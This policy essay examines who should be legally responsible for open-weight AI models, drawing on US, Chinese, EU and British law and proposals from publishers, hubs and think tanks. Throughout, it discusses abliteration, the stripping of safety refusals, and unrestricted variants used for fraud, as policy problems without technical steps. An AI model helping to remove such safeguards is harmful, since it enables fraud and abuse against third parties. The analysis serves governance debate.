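In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code could be protected expression, but it withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion about source code in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*. The argument that code is expression was persuasive because programmers write code partly to explain ideas to each other.

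Weights are less like speech in that respect. Nobody writes them, and nobody can read a billion of them to learn what someone thinks. Henderson and Lemley used nearly the same facts to doubt that copyright protects weights, so a publisher that wins one of these arguments may strengthen its case in the other. Researchers do study weights and exchange them to communicate findings, but most people who download a model only want it to work.

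Even if courts treat a model as speech, that might not protect it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could use the same argument to defend a narrow ban on a model that helps people build weapons. A ban on every abliterated model would be harder to defend, since it would stop novelists and researchers as well as criminals, and a rule against models that express particular political views would be even harder to defend.

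### What export controls could reach

Bernstein's case also shows why export controls are a poor tool for published models. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, but its rules generally do not apply to technology that anyone can obtain freely, and weights posted on a public site are immediately available worldwide.

In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Commerce could try to write a new rule that requires American publishers to get permission before openly releasing a model. A publisher would then have much the same First Amendment argument that Bernstein had.

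Such a rule would bind American companies but leave their Chinese rivals free to publish. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable Chinese open-weight models. Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they can't stop an American from downloading any of these. Controls on advanced chips may slow the training of future models, but they don't affect weights that are already published.

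### What Washington has done about Chinese models

Several US states, including Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025. The bans apply to public employees but not to private companies or home users. Most responded to worries about personal data reaching China, which doesn't happen when someone runs the weights offline.

In July 2026, according to Masnick in *ai safety*, the Trump administration considered a wider restriction, a ban or limit on open-weight models, with arguments much like those once used against TikTok. Nvidia organised an open letter against this. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it came out, but Anthropic, which has not released any open-weight models, did not. No general ban on Chinese weights has followed. The federal government has instead tested them, as it did with GLM-5.3, but its test reports are not binding.

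If the US government did act, it would probably use its power over imports. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology transactions with companies from countries it regards as adversaries. It used that power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, and in 2025 against Chinese software in connected cars. Both cases involved products with a seller and continuing updates, neither of which an open-weight model needs.

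A ban on Chinese weights would most affect application builders and cloud companies, because they have customers and lawyers. It could also make American hubs remove the publishers' official repositories. It would be hard to enforce against derivatives, because a merged and renamed copy of Qwen may carry no sign of its origin, and against home users, who could get the weights from ModelScope or a friend's hard drive.

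Others want the government to encourage American alternatives. Hedlin argues that developing safer open-weight models should be a national priority, since otherwise China will shape the ecosystem that people depend on. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would give legal protection to publishers that meet set conditions. Neither idea is law. A safe harbour could make publishers more willing to document and test their releases, but it would leave victims with fewer parties to sue when a compliant model causes damage.

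### Chinese law follows the service

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind anyone who uses the technology to offer a service to the public in mainland China. The provider is responsible for what the service generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or adjust the model and report it to the authorities. The rules do not cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

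An application builder who puts an open-weight model into a Chinese chatbot therefore takes on the provider's duties, even though someone else trained the model. The duties of a publisher that only uploads weights are less certain, but most large Chinese publishers also run public chat services and have to comply for those. Someone who runs the model privately is not offering a service to anyone.

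The builder's duties can also put pressure on the publisher. In 2024 the Chinese standards body TC260 told service providers that relied on another company's base model to choose one that had been filed with the authorities. A builder who wants to comply will therefore pick a model whose publisher has filed it. No American or European system yet requires open-weight publishers to go through such a process.

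China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and spread the work among more people:

- Services that generate content must add a visible label in many cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata.
- Social networks and other platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and warn viewers when content is, or seems to be, AI-made.
- App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check the labelling materials.
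- Users who post AI-made content must declare it.

No individual or company may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or supply others with a tool for doing so.

A model on a private computer may never add a label, so there would be none to remove. China's rules still apply when the user posts the picture online, because the user must declare that it is AI-generated and the platform must check for signs that it is. California and the EU put most of the burden on whoever supplies the generator, and they cannot keep track of content made with a downloaded one, while China does not try to police private generation and concentrates on publication. If a user declares nothing, China's approach depends on the platform's detection. A service can also leave off the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility.

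TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework is guidance. It creates no penalties and places no legal duty on a volunteer who quantizes a model, although TC260 also drafts national standards that can become binding. The 2025 edition warned that flaws in an open base model spread to the models people build on it. TC260 also wants open-source communities to help strengthen the rules. This treats hubs and developer communities as participants in safety, whereas Chinese law mostly deals with them as platforms, if at all.

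### Britain's offence for tools made to produce child abuse images

British law already made it a crime to create or possess indecent images of children, including realistic ones made with AI. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, adds an offence covering image generators, defined as anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program or information in electronic form. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering one carries up to five years in prison.

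These words can cover almost everyone in the chain. A person who trains a LoRA on abuse images makes or adapts a generator, and someone who merges it into an image model adapts one. An uploader supplies one, and a user who keeps the file on a laptop possesses one, even without running it. Possession rarely matters in the other laws described here, which apply when a company offers something or a person publishes it.

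The law covers only models made or adapted to produce abuse images, so publishing a general image model that people can misuse, or using it in ordinary ways, is not an offence under it. It is less clear whether the law covers an unrestricted variant that will draw anything, because its maker could say that it was adapted to stop refusing, not to produce this material. A prosecutor would look at the training images, the filename, the description and the surrounding messages, much as a hub does when it judges a model's intended use.

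The bill shields hosting companies, including hubs, that do not know they are storing such a generator and remove it promptly after finding out. The Online Safety Act probably also covers hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai, because it applies to services that let users share content with each other and defines content widely enough to include data. These services must assess the risk of illegal material and remove it quickly once they are aware of it. If supplying a generator is a crime, a page that offers one is likely to be illegal content.

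Strict laws on these images meant that publishers could break the law by testing whether their own model would produce them. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups run such tests. An open-weight publisher would need to run them before release.

Britain has also made it an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. The offence took effect in early 2026 and applies to private individuals. A person who uses a local model to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph can therefore commit a crime in Britain without showing it to anyone, although police would still have to learn that the image exists. The EU's ban on systems that make such images appears not to cover personal use.

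## Who should be responsible, and on what do people disagree?

Lawmakers in Europe, America, China and Britain put duties on different people, partly because there is no agreement on who should be responsible. Some people would give most of the responsibility to publishers, because nobody can undo the release of a model. Others would give it to hubs, to the people who do harm, or to each party according to what it controls. Most people combine these views.

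### Publishers, because nobody can undo a release

Since a publisher can do little after release, Tse and colleagues conclude that much of the work of reducing risk has to move to the earliest stages of development. They would judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, whereas a company that hosts its model can judge it as it normally runs, with refusals and monitoring in place.

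At a hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a rule for developers, "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he was responding to incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI was running the agents itself. The publisher of an open-weight model isn't running the model when the harm happens, so a court applying Hawley's rule would still have to decide whether the publisher or the person who altered the model "broke" something.

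Publishers also know little about how people use their models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that placing the whole burden on any one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

### Whoever controls each step

Buytaert, who would match each party's duties to its abilities, once wanted a software regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He has dropped the idea because regulators approve drugs for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He now prefers the example of cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

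The bar is the closest parallel to a hub or a quantizer, because its liability depends on what the staff could see. By that logic, a hub would be liable for hosting a model advertised for ransomware, but not for hosting an ordinary model that a criminal downloaded.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if clear evidence showed that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly systemic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he thought one eventually would. GLM-5.3 came out the following month, and its hacking results bring the first condition closer to being met. The second condition is hard to meet while a publisher in another country can release a similar model.

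### Hubs, because most files pass through them

In January 2025 Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (2026), an essay from the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses this example to argue that hubs like Hugging Face are the "chokepoint" and should have corresponding duties. It says Hugging Face has no regulatory mandate. This overstates the gap, because EU law already requires hosts to deal with illegal content, though that law doesn't require them to check what a model can do.

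Under a milder version, the duty would start when the hub learns of a problem. In a July letter to Hugging Face on behalf of the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan cites an article on audio deepfakes in which Bao Kham Chau and George He argue that companies controlling access to generative AI should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity.

Hugging Face has accepted some of this. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told TIME that the hub can enforce community standards that stop harmful models from spreading. In a 2024 submission to the US government, Hugging Face said that a well-run platform could drastically reduce a model's availability by gating or removing it, and could also steer people towards safer models.

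### Harmful users and deployers, under existing law

In September 2026, Delangue argued that existing computer crime laws are probably enough to govern AI, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool is used. In an August interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), he said that cyberattacks must stay illegal, but he also worried about companies not being accountable for the agents they create.

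He also said the July attack showed that preventing releases "doesn't really work", because the agents came from an unreleased system. That is a good reason not to rely on release rules alone, but we can learn little from it about attacks that use models people have already downloaded.

Delangue does favour some new law, in the form of mandatory disclosure of attacks by AI agents. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council in September that this should include the full record of what each agent did. When an agent runs on a private computer, the attacker may be the only person who has that record.

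A non-profit is already testing existing law by suing OpenAI under California's law on access to computers. It filed the suit in September and is asking for a court order rather than damages. OpenAI is an obvious defendant, but victims of a model running in somebody's home may never learn which model it was or who ran it. In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive has led to renewed calls for liability rules, including from the Italian MEP Brando Benifei. Jahangir (2026) interviewed him for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

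### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

According to Buytaert, more than 230 companies and organisations signed the 2026 industry letter defending open weights. Delangue described what appears to be the same letter, from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other technology executives, as a request for more government support for open models.

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a published statement. According to Buytaert, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

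Nvidia and Anthropic each take a position that suits their business. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and a testing rule that lets a government stop a release would do more harm to a rival whose whole strategy is to publish weights. These interests do not make either company's argument wrong. Amodei's position is compatible with most of Buytaert's, since both accept that some models could be too dangerous to publish. They could still disagree about how much evidence a government needs and who has to produce it.

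### Two proposals that go into detail

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, developed its guidance from a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework more than two years later.

| | Partnership on AI | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | State-of-the-art open models | Open-weight models near the frontier in risky abilities |
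| Method | 15 measures to prevent, detect and respond to harm, matched to parties | Three risk zones that decide whether and how to release |
| Main parties | Publishers, modifiers, hosting services and application builders | Publishers, supported by hubs and others downstream |
| Who answers for harmful modification after release | Suggests measures for each party but does not settle liability | Treats it as an open question |

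The Partnership on AI explains its approach using the example of sexual images made without consent. Publishers can screen training data, modifiers can add filters, hubs can moderate models made to generate such images, and application builders can detect the images and let people report them. Its map of the chain covers quantizers, because it groups people who optimise models for different hardware with those who fine-tune them, but it has no separate place for local runtimes.

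The paper's most useful distinction is between deliberate misuse and reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed decisions. It recommends that product safety rules also address reckless use, and suggests that misuse may call for spending on public safety and on preparing society.

The Partnership on AI's 2024 guidance has had a more visible influence on later proposals than on practice. Tse and colleagues draw on its list of parties and agree that modifiers, hosts and application builders each need their own safety processes. But the documentation that Casper and colleagues checked for ten 2025 model families mentioned neither staged release nor identifying marks, both of which the guidance had listed.

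Tse and colleagues focus on the decision to release a model. A model belongs in their green zone only if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes its refusals or fine-tunes it for harm. The yellow and red zones lead to a restricted release or none. To choose a zone, the publisher weighs the model's capabilities, where people will run it and who might abuse it against society's ability to absorb the damage. The framework gives no formula for this, so two careful people could put GLM-5.3 in different zones.

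The green-zone test in effect requires publishers to anticipate abliteration, but the framework does not say that a publisher who anticipates it badly should be held responsible for the result. Z.AI co-wrote the framework and is itself a publisher, so it has an interest in whether publishers are held responsible. The framework also leaves out most models that fit on a laptop, to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem.

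### A careless copy in a health app

Suppose a company sells a phone app that answers questions about medicines. To save memory, the app uses a 3-bit copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights. A volunteer made the copy without an importance matrix and never tested it. The copy writes fluently but confuses two drugs with similar names, and somebody takes a dangerous dose.

| Who | What they could have done | Cost | What they knew |
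|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Release its own tested small copies | Modest, once per model | That people would compress the model, but not for what |
| Quantizer | Test the file, or label it untested | Seconds to hours per file | How they made it, but not who would use it |
| Hub | Show whether anyone had tested the copy | Small per file, large across the site | The parent model and the downloads |
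| Runtime developer | Warn about very low precision | One software change | The file's format |
| App builder | Test this exact file on medical questions | About a working day | The purpose, the users and the danger |
| User | Ask a pharmacist | A few minutes | That the app sounded sure |

The estimate of one day for the builder is rough. Generating 500 answers of 300 tokens each takes about 35 minutes at 72 tokens a second, a speed that a much larger model can reach. A pharmacist who spends a minute on each answer needs a little over eight hours.

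Buytaert's rule and existing law both suggest that the builder should be responsible, because the builder had the most knowledge and could easily act on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes something similar for regulated industries, keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible while also considering what its suppliers contributed. A rule that put most of the duty on the publisher would not address the mistake, because the original model may have been able to distinguish the two drugs. Making the hub responsible for every weak copy would also cover thousands of files that people use only for experiments.

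However, the builder's test can miss rare faults. If one answer in 100 is dangerous, the chance that all 500 test answers are fine is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the builder would probably miss the fault. Faults that rare show up when somebody collects reports from many applications. The publisher or the hub could do this more easily than any single builder, and incident reporting is one of the Partnership on AI's 15 measures.

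### An unrestricted variant used for fraud

Suppose someone downloads an abliterated model to a laptop and uses it to write thousands of messages to elderly people, pretending in each one to be a grandchild who needs money.

Abliteration undid the publisher's safety training, and filtering the training data would not have helped, since a plea for money requires no specialist knowledge. The publisher could have withheld the weights, but every honest user would have lost access too, and the fraudster would have picked another model. Whoever abliterated the model knew that it would no longer refuse requests, but not that this person would download it. The hub knew much the same from the model's tags and could have removed its page in minutes. A filter in the runtime would have worked only until the fraudster found the setting to turn it off.

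It is also unclear how much the missing refusals mattered. In its 2024 submission, Hugging Face argued that open-weight models are riskier than hosted ones only under certain conditions, including that software can easily recognise the malicious content. A fake message from a grandchild looks like a real one, so a hosted model might have written it too. The fraudster's main gain from running the model at home is probably privacy. A hosting company could notice one account producing thousands of nearly identical pleas, and it would usually have payment details to give the police.

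Delangue and Buytaert are right that the fraudster deserves the blame, but that does little to help the victims if nobody can find the fraudster. Banks and telephone companies may be better placed to prevent the loss than anyone in the model's supply chain, because they see the unusual payments or the large numbers of messages. This is the kind of preparation for misuse that the Partnership on AI has in mind.

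If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, punishing the user afterwards would be no remedy, and the case for stopping the publisher from releasing it would be much stronger. Buytaert's definition of catastrophic harm expressly excludes fraud and ordinary product failures, so neither would justify blocking a release under his test.

### How much does easy access matter?

People who want model hubs to act against variants with their refusals removed assume that these ready-made variants enable harm that would not otherwise happen. Their opponents reply that anyone serious about causing harm can remove the refusals themselves.

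Nobody has measured well how much harm ready-made variants add. A hub could rank a random half of its unrestricted variants lower in search results and count how many downloads disappear, though some people would go elsewhere. Police could record whether the models on seized computers were ready-made, but that evidence would over-represent unskilled offenders, who are easier to catch. Researchers could also ask people with no experience of machine learning to remove a harmless restriction from a model, and see how many manage it in an afternoon. If a coding agent can do the work for them, removing ready-made variants will achieve less each year.

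### Can an intermediary judge what a model is for?

Delangue told the Security Council that the safeguards that blocked his team in July could not tell defenders from attackers. Those safeguards had access to the team's requests. A hub has no access to the requests people make to models on their own computers, so telling defenders from attackers should be even harder there.

Hugging Face wrote in 2024 that models designed specifically for harassment or nonconsensual sexual images are best compared to malware, and that it moderates them. The company therefore accepts that it can judge some models. The dispute is about general-purpose variants, which will help someone commit theft as readily as write a novel.

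Several hubs could run a blind trial in which their moderators review the same few hundred repositories, then compare the decisions. The moderators might agree about add-ons that make nude images of a named person but disagree about abliterated language models, in which case a legal duty could reasonably cover only the add-ons. Hubs could also publish how often they reverse a removal on appeal.

### Would new duties mainly burden people who already comply?

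The CEPS essay proposes giving hubs new duties instead of banning models. It rejects a ban partly because the files spread through mirrors and torrents, but people could use the same routes to avoid the hubs. Buytaert also argues that a rule only the largest labs can afford to comply with may protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

This objection is strong against rules aimed at the fraudster, who will ignore them, but much weaker against rules for the health app, because people who make careless mistakes would mostly follow a rule if there was one. A company that sells medical advice can afford a day of testing, and would probably do it if an app store or a regulator asked.

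California's duty on sites that host image generators, which starts in January 2027, could provide some evidence. The objection will look right if hubs remove thousands of models and the downloads reappear on sites that ignore the law, but weaker if most makers add the required marks and keep uploading. Somebody would have to count the models and downloads before the duty begins in less than four weeks.
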